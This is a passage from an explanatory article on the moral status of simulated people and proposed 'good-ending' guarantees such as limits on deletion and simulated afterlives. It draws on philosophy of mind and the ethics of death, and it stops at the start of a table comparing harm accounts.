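# Should simulated people be guaranteed a good ending? Moral status and rules fixed in advance

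## What a simulated person is and what the proposed guarantees say

A simulated person is a mind with a person's capacities that runs as a computation, either inside a simulated world or on its own. Nobody has made one, but philosophers and people on internet forums have asked what the makers would owe such a person, and whether they should commit to a good-ending guarantee before the first one runs. A good-ending guarantee is a rule, made before a simulation starts, that every person in it will have an ending of a stated quality. The simplest version sets a minimum time for which each person must run. Fuller versions restrict deletion, promise compensation, or add a pleasant afterlife for everyone once the simulation has served its purpose.

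Such a rule makes sense only if simulated people have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake and can be wronged. A spreadsheet has no moral status, so deleting it may wrong its owner but not the spreadsheet. Whether a mind made of computation could have moral status is disputed, but the proposals mostly assume that it could, or that the chance is too large to ignore. The other party to the guarantee is the simulator, meaning whoever starts, controls and can stop the simulation. That might be a university, a company, an army, or an AI system that models people while doing another task.

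### Copies, new people and scripted characters

One way to make a simulated person would be to copy a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation merely matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation produces them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The paper's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory from the trace that held it, or report that there was none.

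Suppose that a laboratory preserves a schoolteacher's brain after her death, images it slice by slice and runs the reconstruction on a computer. If the emulation is a good one, somebody wakes up in the computer with the schoolteacher's memories, attachments and opinions. Whether it is good is a further question, since Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as something to measure separately. Writers on simulated people use the word "simulation" more loosely than neuroscientists do, for any mind or world run on a computer. The emulated schoolteacher is a simulated person in that looser sense.

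A simulated person could also be new, with no original. *The simulation hypothesis and the heaven clause*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes one way this could happen. A company with vastly more computing power than anyone has today reruns something like human evolution and discards every branch that strays from the rough course of human history. It ends up with a world whose inhabitants marry, raise children, have affairs and commit murder. A boy born in that world to simulated parents is as much a simulated person as the schoolteacher, but unlike her, who could have agreed to the scan or refused it, he had no earlier life in which to consent to being simulated.

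The third kind of simulated person is a scripted character, which has no experiences. The same essay describes the epidemic model that Imperial College London built in 2020, in which each "person" was a database object with demographics, a health state and social links. When one of these people goes from infected to dead, only a stored value changes. A video game shopkeeper who repeats four lines of dialogue is also a scripted character. No guarantee applies to these characters because there is no one to receive it. This distinction could be hard to apply in practice, because a large simulated world might well mix a few copied people, many new ones and a crowd of scripted extras. They could be hard to tell apart from the outside, since the diary model already writes fluently in the first person.

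All of this is far off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues' online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, nobody had recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any organism as of 2025, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. The most advanced work is on the fruit fly. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined a later wave of virtual-fly demonstrations and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a simulated human brain "likely a few decades" away.

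### What a simulator can do

A simulated person, including their moods and memories, would be at any instant a stored set of numbers, and the program would compute the next instant from the current one. All of the simulator's special powers come from the person being stored and computed in this way.

The simplest thing a simulator can do is pause the computation, keeping its state so that it can resume. If the person's whole world stops too, they notice nothing, whether the gap lasts a second or a century. A simulator can also save the state and restore it later. Restoring Tuesday's state on Friday removes three days from the person's life, and they don't know those days happened. Loading the state on two machines creates two people with the same past and an equally good claim to it. If a state has been saved, a death inside the simulated world needn't be final, which is why an afterlife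 can be proposed as an engineering project.

The speed of a simulation can also be adjusted, so subjective time, the time the simulated person lives through, can differ from time on the simulator's clock. The heaven clause essay describes ages of suffering passing in the thirty seconds a progress bar takes to fill. Fitting even one eighty-year life into half a minute would require the computation to run about 84 million times faster than a biological life. That example is extreme, but at a much lower speed a simulated person could still live through a whole childhood between one meeting and the next.

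Editing is the most intimate of these powers, because anyone who can change the stored numbers can in principle remove a grief or add a loyalty, if they know which numbers to change. Deletion destroys the final stored state, so the person can never resume.

Parents can decide where a child lives and what it learns, and states can imprison and kill, but neither can return a person to an earlier state, as an experimenter can with a simulated person. An experimenter who wants a simulated person to agree to something can ask, restore the earlier state after a refusal, ask again in different words, and keep only the run that ended in a yes. The person in that run did agree and remembers no pressure, but it would be odd to give that agreement much weight.

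Carrick Flynn, whose 2015 proposal is the main early source for a guarantee, did not think these powers put simulators in a class of their own. He compared running a simulation to founding a sperm bank. The simulator only rearranges parts of a world that already exists, in a way that leads to more lives, and this differs from ordinary human influence in scale. A commenter replied that a being who stands outside a world, is free of its physics and can change it at will looks very much like a god to the people inside. Flynn seems right that simulation involves nothing supernatural, but his comparison leaves out what a simulator can do after lives begin, such as pausing the people it created, which the founder of a sperm bank cannot do.

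Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulation on the scale of a human brain would need roughly one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and about ten billion billion arithmetic operations a second. A paused person would need only the storage, while a running person would also need the processors for as long as they run. If a simulator has promised never to delete anyone and its budget is shrinking, an obvious way to save money without breaking the promise is to keep the person's file and never resume it.

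### Flynn's proposal and the heaven clause

The user crmflynn published *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* on LessWrong on 2 November 2015. The user is most likely Carrick Flynn, because the same account later cross-posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), which appeared elsewhere under his full name. Flynn became the founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, according to his Brookings contributor page, *Carrick Flynn*.

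The post describes a simulation in two phases. People first live in a world much like ours, and this life serves the simulator's purpose. When they die, the simulation moves them into an afterlife meant for their own good, which they share with everyone who died before them. Flynn wanted the afterlife to be extremely long, though finite. The inhabitants would be new people, reunited with their own simulated relatives. He thought it very doubtful that anyone could reconstruct the actual dead. He preferred to keep both phases in one continuous simulation to avoid the old puzzle of whether a teleporter that takes a person apart and assembles them elsewhere has moved them or has killed them and made a replica.

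Flynn proposes the legal guarantees in a brief comment under the post. He pictures a small, dedicated group that raises money and lobbies for laws giving all simulated people "a minimum duration of afterlife meeting certain specifications". He would also ban AIs from simulating human civilisation to gather information without afterwards "retiring" the people to a heaven, and he would ban simulated hell absolutely. He gives no number of years and no specifications, and he leaves open whether dogs, fetuses or AIs would qualify and who would decide.

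The ban on unretired simulations came from a worry that a superintelligent AI, asked to work out what humanity really wants, might be able to answer only by running many simulated worlds and watching what their inhabitants do. The inhabitants would then be a by-product of someone else's question, and any harm to them would be what the literature calls mind crime, harm to minds that exist only inside a computation. Flynn argued that an instruction to retire them has to be in place before anyone asks the AI.

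Flynn mentioned the laws as an example of what a movement might push for, not as a worked-out bill, and said he was not sure such simulations should run at all. He was mainly interested in whether building them would give the builders reason to expect an afterlife of their own, but he also gave a simpler motive, that providing an afterlife would be a nice thing to do for the people who got it.

*The simulation hypothesis and the heaven clause* is a later essay (it mentions ChatGPT) and a minor source. It is presented as a fun thought experiment, and LessWrong's moderators marked it as falling slightly short of the forum's standard for new contributors. It is useful because it puts the guarantee in a commercial setting. Like Flynn, the essay starts from Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that we are almost certainly living in a simulation unless civilisations never manage to run many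 simulations of conscious beings or choose not to. It then argues that hedge funds, intelligence agencies, political campaigns and armies would pay for such worlds, because they all want accurate forecasts of human behaviour and none can risk going without while rivals buy. The simulations have to include suffering, since a world without villains, earthquakes or bone cancer would produce poor forecasts. In the central example, a Pentagon analyst in 2180 forks a branch of a commercial world model to test a campaign. Once the branch reaches 2190, the analyst has the data, and running it any longer would waste money.

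Under the heaven clause, simulated people who are no longer useful go on existing outside the main simulation, in "whatever their version of peace and happiness is", on generous terms that outsiders can verify. Flynn looked to legislation, but the essay suggests that companies might accept the clause because aftercare would be good publicity. Publicity is a weak incentive, especially for a firm whose customers are intelligence agencies, and relying on it is hard to reconcile with the essay's own claim that competition defeats ethical restraint.

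The two proposals also start the afterlife at different times. Suppose a clerk named Ana dies in 2183 in the analyst's war. Under Flynn's design, she enters the afterlife when she dies. The heaven clause takes effect when the project ends, seven years later, and whether it covers her depends on whether anyone saved her state. The essay does not settle this, and many people in a wargame would be in Ana's position.

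### The clauses such a rule could contain

"A good ending" can stand for at least five different promises, and a simulator could keep some of them while breaking the rest.

A minimum-duration rule requires that a simulated person, or their afterlife phase, run for at least a stated time. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how long is long enough and whose clock to use. If Ana ran at a hundredth of normal speed, thirty years on the simulator's calendar would give her about 110 days. A worse problem is that a duration rule with no condition on quality would oblige the simulator to keep running someone in agony until the term was up.

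Limits on deletion protect the stored state. It is unclear whether destroying a file harms anyone and, if it does, whether keeping the file forever without running it is any better. Copies make the question harder, because it is not obvious that erasing one of two identical Anas deprives anyone of anything if their experiences have not yet diverged.

An afterlife phase requires new experience, so storage alone can't provide it. The phase needs a starting point, a standard of quality and somebody to set that standard. The person who wakes up must also be the one who died, because otherwise someone else would receive what Ana was promised.

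Compensation overlaps with an afterlife, but the simulator owes it for harm done in the first life. A person whose first life went well might therefore get none, whereas an afterlife clause would cover everybody. It is unclear whether later happiness can make up for earlier suffering at all, particularly when the sufferer never agreed to the exchange.

A ban on simulated hells is the cheapest clause to obey, because a simulator only has to refrain from building one, while the other four require paying for storage or processors long after the useful work is over. The ban is harder to define, because it would have to specify how much suffering, for how long and with what prospect of an end, makes a simulated world a hell, and whether the first life counts. Flynn wanted hell forbidden outright, while the heaven clause essay accepts simulated bone cancer for the sake of accuracy.

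## Whether a simulated person would have moral status

A dog, unlike a spreadsheet, has moral status. Bostrom (2018) points out in *The Interests of Digital Minds* that kicking a dog is wrong even if its owner dislikes dogs and gave permission, because the kick harms the dog.

The usual argument that simulated people would have moral status too has three premises:

1. Any being that has conscious experiences has moral status.
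2. Whether a being is conscious depends on its functional organisation, meaning the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever the parts are made of.
3. A simulated person has the same relevant functional organisation as a conscious human being.

It follows that a simulated person has moral status. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one premise.

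A being is "conscious" here if there is something it is like to be that being, a definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. David Chalmers defends the first premise in the chapter of *Reality+* (2022) that asks whether simulated lives matter. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless somebody diverts it towards a group of zombies, which in philosophy are beings that behave just as people do but have no experiences. Chalmers would divert it. He also imagines Vulcans, who think and perceive but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion, and he believes killing them would still be badly wrong. He therefore bases moral status on consciousness of any kind, while other writers require sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain) or personhood (roughly, self-awareness and reasoning). The choice matters a great deal for simulated insects but less for an emulated schoolteacher,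 who, if conscious at all, would presumably also feel pain and reason about her situation.

The second premise is a form of functionalism. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s that a mental state such as pain is best defined by its role, whatever physical thing plays that role. If so, the same mental state could occur in systems made of different materials.

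Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's principle of substrate non-discrimination, from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is easy to confuse with this premise. According to the principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon. Being made of silicon therefore doesn't in itself lower a being's moral status, but the principle assumes that the two beings have the same experience, so it can't show that silicon has any. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add a companion principle that how a being came to exist makes no moral difference. The boy born inside a simulated world would then have the same status as the schoolteacher whose brain somebody scanned, if their minds were alike.

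### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers gave the best-known argument for the second premise in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one neuron in a patient's brain with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so the patient's behavior doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon.

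If the silicon brain has no experiences, the patient's consciousness either vanished suddenly or faded gradually as the neurons were replaced. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron among billions took the patient from full experience to none, which would be unlike anything else known about brains. If it faded, at some stage the patient looked at a ripe tomato, experienced a washed-out pink and sincerely reported a vivid red. Some people are wrong about their own experience in this way, such as patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. But their thinking is impaired, whereas the half-silicon patient reasons as well as ever. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience never changed.

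In a second version, the surgeon leaves a patch of visual cortex in place and installs a silicon duplicate beside it, with a switch between them. If the silicon produced a different experience, say blue where the neurons produced red, then the tomato would change colour for the patient each time someone flipped the switch. The patient would never notice the change, because the two circuits function identically and noticing would be a functional difference.

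These arguments concern the laws of nature. Chalmers thinks zombies are conceivable, and elsewhere he uses them to argue that physics alone doesn't explain consciousness. He denies only that anyone could build one in this world by copying a brain's organisation.

Ned Block had earlier argued against functionalism with a different case. In Elamrani's account, a hundred billion people each play the part of one neuron and signal to one another by radio, together reproducing the organisation of a brain. Block thought it absurd that the crowd as a whole would feel anything. Chalmers replied with a similar case, in which a tiny person replaces each neuron in turn, and asked again when the experience is supposed to disappear. This reply works for readers who trust the tomato patient's reports, but those who find a conscious crowd more absurd than a mistaken patient can conclude instead that the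 experience does disappear during the replacement.

A real operation resembles this surgery in a limited way. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) describes researchers who implanted electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex and evoked simple visual experiences. The researchers know this because the patient reported the experiences. But nearly all of the patient's brain was still alive, and the electrodes only stimulated it.

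### The biological objection

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a view called biological naturalism. Only living things would be conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon. He doesn't rule out a conscious artefact, but says it may have to be closer to a biological system than a conventional digital computer is.

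In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two claims that biological naturalists might be making, and Klatzmann and Doerig draw a similar distinction. Some mean that living tissue does things that computers can't do. That is an objection to the third premise, because a simulated person would lack part of the organisation that matters. Others mean that a computer could do everything a brain does and still feel nothing, which is an objection to the second premise.

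Seth gives reasons to suspect that computers can't do everything. A digital computer follows an algorithm, in which only the order of the steps matters, while a brain may depend on exact timing, on continuous electromagnetic fields and on chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. Digital machines can approximate such processes but generally can't reproduce them exactly. *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an interview with Alex O'Connor, also covers the point that neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism as well.

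Klatzmann and Doerig reply by comparing brain emulation to weather forecasting. The atmosphere is continuous and chaotic, so a digital model's forecast soon departs from the actual weather, but the model can still get the size, speed and structure of hurricanes right. An emulated schoolteacher might likewise order tea on a morning when the original would have ordered coffee, and still be conscious. To defeat the third premise, a biological naturalist has to find a feature that machines can't have and show that consciousness depends on it. According to Klatzmann and Doerig, nobody has done both. For instance, experiments link consciousness to the way neurons combine signals along their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Schwitzgebel adds that most of the leading scientific candidates for what consciousness depends on, such as integrating a lot of information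 or monitoring one's own mental states, seem to be things ordinary computers could do.

This version of the objection may still be right about a particular simulation. A company that left out metabolism to save money could produce something that talks like a person but lacks whatever metabolism contributes. A developer who suspects this can add the missing detail for more money.

Adding detail to a simulation can't satisfy the other version, which holds that even functions such as self-maintenance have to come from biological mechanisms with the right low-level causal powers. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, attributes this view to both Seth and the late philosopher John Searle. Block defends a related possibility in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which his website lists as a 2026 article. According to a summary of the paper in SelfAwarePatterns'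 *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block thinks that the biological processes underneath the brain's computations may be necessary for consciousness. Engineers can build the same logic gate from wires or from water pipes, and on this view it could matter which they used. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on metaphysical grounds. It argues that a subject needs a boundary that it maintains by continually producing itself, as a cell does, whereas an AI is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, and people choose where to draw its edges.

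People who doubt that a simulated person would be conscious often say that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replied that a simulated calculator really does add. That is true, so the hurricane comparison doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether consciousness is more like adding or more like rain.

Schwitzgebel's reply is stronger. He argues that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved elsewhere with very different chemistry, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only creatures built like us were conscious. Anyone who accepts that such aliens are conscious has to explain why their chemistry is close enough to ours and a computer's is not. Schwitzgebel also finds it strange that consciousness should make no difference to how a creature learns, speaks, plans or cooperates, as this version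 of the objection requires, though he doesn't claim to have ruled the objection out.

Klatzmann and Doerig object that nobody could test biological naturalism. If a chip takes over part of a patient's brain and does the same processing, the patient will go on reporting the same experiences, whether or not the experiences have stopped. Klatzmann and Doerig concede that an untestable view can still be true. Their point also counts against confidence in the opposing view, because the patient's behaviour can't show a convinced biological naturalist that the experiences continue. Even decades of fluent conversation with an emulated schoolteacher might not settle the disagreement.

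Biological naturalists also disagree about which feature of life consciousness depends on. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general position but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely on predictive processing, a theory of the brain as a prediction engine. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Nobody can yet say, therefore, what a simulated person would be missing, though Kleiner's argument doesn't refute Seth's position.

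### Minds that anyone can copy

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks for a moral difference between people and programs that doesn't depend on which of them are conscious. Quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson conjectures that if a brain amplifies microscopic quantum events into decisions, then perhaps nobody could copy it exactly without destroying it, or even assign reliable probabilities to what its owner will do. But anyone with access to a program on an ordinary digital computer can copy it, trace it line by line and predict it.

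Aaronson sees that this could license a "meatist" double standard, in which people delete emulations freely because they lack the magic ingredient. He calls this possibly the most pressing objection to his project. In reply, he proposes a principle against irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. The principle condemns murder, and also the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Deleting the last copy of an emulated person would count as murder, while deleting one that somebody has backed up would be at worst like damaging property. (Whether a backup really makes deletion harmless is a question for the next section.)

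Aaronson's proposal gives even a firm sceptic about machine consciousness a reason not to delete the last copy of a simulated person. But it leaves out too much to serve as an account of moral status. Suppose a laboratory runs the schoolteacher in agony for a year and saves her state every night. Nothing irreplaceable is lost, so Aaronson's principle doesn't condemn this treatment. And he explains why deleting a last copy is like murder by appealing to what the rest of society loses. That is a reason to preserve her, but it doesn't explain how she matters for her own sake.

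It also makes a person's protection depend on the state of technology. If somebody built a perfect brain scanner, ordinary people with backups would become as replaceable as emulations. Aaronson accepts that his physical conjecture could be false and says he remains sceptical of the whole picture.

### Whether running a simulation does anything to anyone

The physicist Markus Müller accepts that simulated people can be conscious in the same sense as people who are born, but he denies that starting a simulation creates them or that stopping it ends them. If he is right, many simulators might have no one to protect even if the argument from functional organisation succeeds.

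Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, begins by dropping the assumption that observers live in an external world. In his theory, an observer simply is an observer state, which is all the information in somebody's memory and current observations, written as a string of bits. One law fixes how likely each next state is, given the present one, and it favours whatever a short program would produce. Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, which its author revised in August 2026, gives the formula in outline:

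$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-|p|}\qquad\qquad M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Here x is the present state and b is the next bit. The sum runs over every program p that makes a universal computer U print something beginning with x. The length of the program in bits is |p|, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The formula has no term for the number of physical copies of the observer, or for whether anyone has switched a computer on.

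Müller applies this to Alice, a simulated guinea pig who is enjoying some cabbage and whose simulation is about to put her through a painful medical procedure. Suppose the simulation is closed, meaning it takes in no outside information after it starts, except random bits. If Alice is complex enough, her own chance of suffering next will be high. But it would be just as high if nobody ran the program, because it comes from the mathematical existence of a simple process in which she suffers. Müller concludes that running a closed simulation "merely displays" its world and is no more harmful than watching a documentary about a war. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) draws the same conclusion about shutting down a closed simulation, arguing that it is more of a "movie" than a "zoo" and that its inhabitants carry on essentially unaffected after the shutdown.

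In an open simulation, by contrast, programmers intervene or talk to Alice. The outside world then becomes part of the process that best predicts her future, and the programmers' choices affect what happens to her, so torturing her would be a real mind crime. Müller counts flesh-and-blood animals as open simulations too, so his view doesn't excuse cruelty to them.

A good-ending guarantee would protect nobody in a closed simulation, since the world with the afterlife and the world without it both exist as mathematics whichever one the simulator runs. But many proposed simulations would be open, meaning that someone outside intervenes while they run. For example, an analyst might add a military campaign, or a simulator might move the dead somewhere pleasant by hand.

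This view oddly implies that someone who programs a thousand years of torment in advance and never intervenes has harmed no one, while someone who intervenes to comfort a victim becomes partly responsible for what follows. Müller comes close to accepting this when he advises people not to talk to their simulations, and to be nice if they do.

Sienicki, who is broadly sympathetic to the theory, warns against drawing moral conclusions directly from it. A law about which states follow which doesn't assign anybody rights or welfare. Sienicki writes that nobody should infer that ending a physical implementation is harmless just because some continuation may remain possible. That inference would need further premises about consciousness, welfare, identity and who can be wronged. Müller's torture example relies on one such premise, that a simulator is blameless if the suffering would have been equally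 likely without the simulation. Also, in the best-developed version of the theory, an observer's state can only grow, so that version can't represent forgetting, and death or deletion may well involve a great deal of it.

Even without Müller's physics, it is hard to say what the act of computing contributes. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the difficulty vivid in a short story. The djinn in Aguirre's *A Simulacrum of Revenge* wants a human to suffer over and over, and it believes that a computational equivalent is as good as the original. It scans the human and simulates every particle, step by step, with some pain mixed in. This is exhausting, so the djinn looks for a shortcut. It rewrites the human's quantum state as a sum of states of definite energy, which physicists write as

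$$|\psi(t)\rangle=\sum_n c_n\,e^{-iE_nt/\hbar}\,|E_n\rangle$$

Each term now changes just by rotating a complex number, so the djinn can work out the state at any time t without computing the moments in between.

The djinn then worries about whether the human would suffer only a tenth as much if it computed only a tenth of the moments. The hard part of the work was finding the energy states, so perhaps the suffering happened then, or one step before that calculation finished. But finding them only re-described what the djinn had already specified, so perhaps the suffering began when it chose the starting state and the equations, before computing anything. In that case, merely imagining a slightly different starting state, in which the human is blissfully happy, would create happiness, and the djinn can't believe it has that much power.

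One response, Müller's, is that the computing never mattered. Another, Seth's, is that the djinn never had a sufferer. A third keeps the argument from functional organisation but takes "organisation" to mean causes and effects. In the step-by-step simulation, each state of the simulated brain produces the next one, as in a living brain. In the shortcut, the djinn calculates Tuesday's state and Friday's state separately from the same formula, so Tuesday's pain plays no part in producing Friday's memory of it. A functionalist can therefore say that the first method produces suffering and the second only describes it. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguished emulation from simulation by the internal causal dynamics. The boundary is still unclear, since a programmer could skip some steps and keep others, and nobody knows how many can be skipped before there is no longer a mind.

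### Acting on a ten per cent chance

Few people who have followed these disputes will be certain of either answer. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, 25 per cent expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. Those figures are for AI in general, and a faithful emulation of a human brain might be more likely to be conscious than a chatbot.

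One way to estimate the probability that a simulated person has moral status is to combine the probabilities of the argument's premises. Suppose somebody is 95 per cent sure that consciousness suffices for moral status, 40 per cent sure that consciousness depends on functional organisation, and, if it does, 25 per cent sure that a particular company's simulated people have the right organisation. If the first judgement is independent of the others, multiplying gives 9.5 per cent. This is a minimum, because the company's simulated people might have moral status for some reason outside the argument. Bostrom notes that it isn't obvious that moral claims require sentience.

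If the company runs a million simulated people, a 10 per cent credence that they are conscious gives an expected 100,000 beings with moral status. If a wrong is worse the more people it affects, deleting the million looks about as serious as deleting 100,000 people who are certainly conscious.

The 100,000 is an average, and the actual number could not be 100,000 here. The simulated people share a design, so probably either all of them are conscious or none are. The company faces a 90 per cent chance that it is only erasing data and a 10 per cent chance that it is wronging a million people. If the chances were independent from person to person, the true number would almost certainly be within a thousand or so of 100,000. Someone especially anxious to avoid catastrophes will treat the two cases differently, although the expected number is the same.

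Other critics object to the 10 per cent figure. It isn't based on a record of past cases or an agreed theory, and someone who knows the same facts could defend 1 per cent or 60 per cent. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and Aaronson uses the term for uncertainty that nobody has an agreed way to quantify. Multiplying such a number by a million gives a result that looks much more reliable than the guess it is based on.

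Multiplying the probability of consciousness by the number of beings can also let very small probabilities determine the decision. If someone assigns a one-in-a-billion chance that a billion billion programs are conscious, the expected number of conscious beings is a billion, enough to outweigh the certain interests of every person in a large country. Bostrom described the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Defenders of multiplication reply that a company could then split one risky project into thousands of small ones, each with a risk below the threshold, and ignore all the risks.

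Another objection is that moral status doesn't come in expected amounts. A simulated person with a 10 per cent chance of being conscious is not a tenth of a person, and on a rights-based view, the simulator's first duty is to avoid recklessness. Bostrom's own example fits this view. Two pest exterminators have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them hears what might be a knock. The other asks whether it could have been the wind and, when told it could, tells him to start fumigating. We can see that this is wrong without estimating how many people are inside. Jonathan Birch takes a similar line in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), arguing that a realistic possibility of sentience calls for precautions in proportion to the risk, and that public deliberation should decide what is proportionate.

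If the simulated people turn out to feel nothing, precautions taken for them will have used money and attention that could have helped beings who certainly do feel. Bostrom recommends looking for easy and inexpensive steps, and not programming torment that serves no purpose would be one. Keeping everyone on file would be harder and more expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each brain would take one to three petabytes, so storing the million would take one to three billion terabytes unless somebody found a way to compress them.

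## When pausing, deleting or resetting a simulation harms someone

Storing the files of a million simulated people makes sense only if losing the files would be bad for those people, and that needs an argument when the ending is painless. Suppose an engineer stops the program of Ana, the simulated clerk, halfway through a good lunch and erases every copy of her. She feels no pain or fear, and she never finds out. If this doesn't harm her, a guarantee could drop its minimum duration and its limits on deletion, and keep little besides the ban on hells.

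### What a painless ending takes away

The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument in detail. A shortened version has three premises:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad.
2. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes her to have such experiences.
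3. Being dead is not an experience and doesn't cause any.

It follows that being dead is neither good nor bad for Ana. Dying can still be bad if it hurts, but her death was painless. *Death does not harm the one who dies*, a modern defence of Epicurus, relies on the related point that after a death there is no one left to harm.

The second premise is the weak one. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even if it never gives him any pleasure. The same drug would be bad for him if it made him sleep through his daughter's wedding. The premise also implies that if Ana were in a simulated hell, with years of agony ahead, deleting her would do her no good, since it wouldn't give her any pleasant experiences. Hardly anyone believes that, and if deletion can benefit Ana by sparing her bad years, it is hard to see why it can't harm her by depriving her of good ones.

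Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that death is bad because it deprives the person of the good life they would otherwise have had, a view known as the deprivation account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Her death is bad for her if she would otherwise have had twenty-five good years followed by five bad ones, but it is probably good for her if she would have had twenty-five bad years followed by five good ones.

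What would otherwise have happened to a simulated person is largely up to the simulator. If a company stops Ana at fifty, the fairer comparison is with her carrying on, as the company could have allowed, even if it always planned to stop her then. If the plan meant that stopping her took nothing from her, an engineer who deleted her at noon could claim the same because a colleague would have done it at one o'clock, and nobody would accept that. Nagel raises a similar problem about old age, asking whether dying at 82 is a misfortune when people can't live much beyond a hundred. He observes that a person's future seems open-ended from the inside. Ana's future would seem open-ended to her too, and she has no natural lifespan to limit it.

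The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that death deprives people of good life but thinks the size of the loss also depends on something else. On the plain deprivation account, the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist, because that is when the most life lies ahead. A 28-week-old fetus would then lose more than a teenager, which McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, finds hard to believe. He weights the loss by how strongly the individual is connected to their own future through memory, character, belief and intention. The result is what he calls a time-relative interest. McMahan says only that the loss depends on both factors, but the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

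$$L_{\text{plain}}=\sum_t g_t\qquad\qquad L_{\text{time-relative}}=\sum_t c_t\,g_t$$

Here g is how good year t would have been, and c is the strength of the person's connection to that year, between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana has forty good years ahead, each worth 1, with an average connection of 0.6. She loses 40 on the plain account and 24 on the time-relative one. A newborn in her world, with eighty such years ahead and an average connection of 0.01, loses 80 on the plain account and 0.8 on the time-relative one. The low figure for newborns wouldn't apply to an emulated schoolteacher, because she has her memories and plans from the first second she runs.

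John Broome objects that a person's interests could then conflict from one time to another. In his example, a woman of ninety will die painlessly unless she has a painful treatment that would give her five more years. If she is weakly connected to those years at ninety but was strongly connected to them at thirty, then at thirty she had reason to make sure she couldn't refuse the treatment, and at ninety she has reason to refuse it. McMahan doubts that the example is possible as stated, since any memory from thirty that she still has at 95 she must also have at ninety, but he thinks such conflicts are real. Derek Parfit, whose work on identity McMahan builds on, described a young Russian socialist who signs away the land he will inherit because he expects to grow less generous. A simulated person who signs an instruction on her first day about when to delete her could likewise be acting against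 her later interests.

It is harder to say what could connect a simulated person to her future. Parfit thought that a later mental state could continue an earlier one if the two were similar enough, whatever caused the similarity. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, requires both to be states of the same functional brain matter, so he would have no self-interested reason to care about a perfect replica's future. Ana has no brain matter. If the equivalent is a particular set of chips, moving her to another machine ends her, and a saved file can't bring her back. *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* argues that McMahan's brain-based view of identity and his account of death's badness are an unstable combination even for human beings. Requiring the same matter looks especially arbitrary for simulated people, because the program runs the same way on either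 machine. But anyone who accepts that requirement should think that backups have no value for the people saved in them.

### Six things a simulator can do

The table assumes that Ana's future would have been good and that stored data can connect her to it.

| Operation | Epicurus | Deprivation account | Time-relative interests |
|---|---|---|---|
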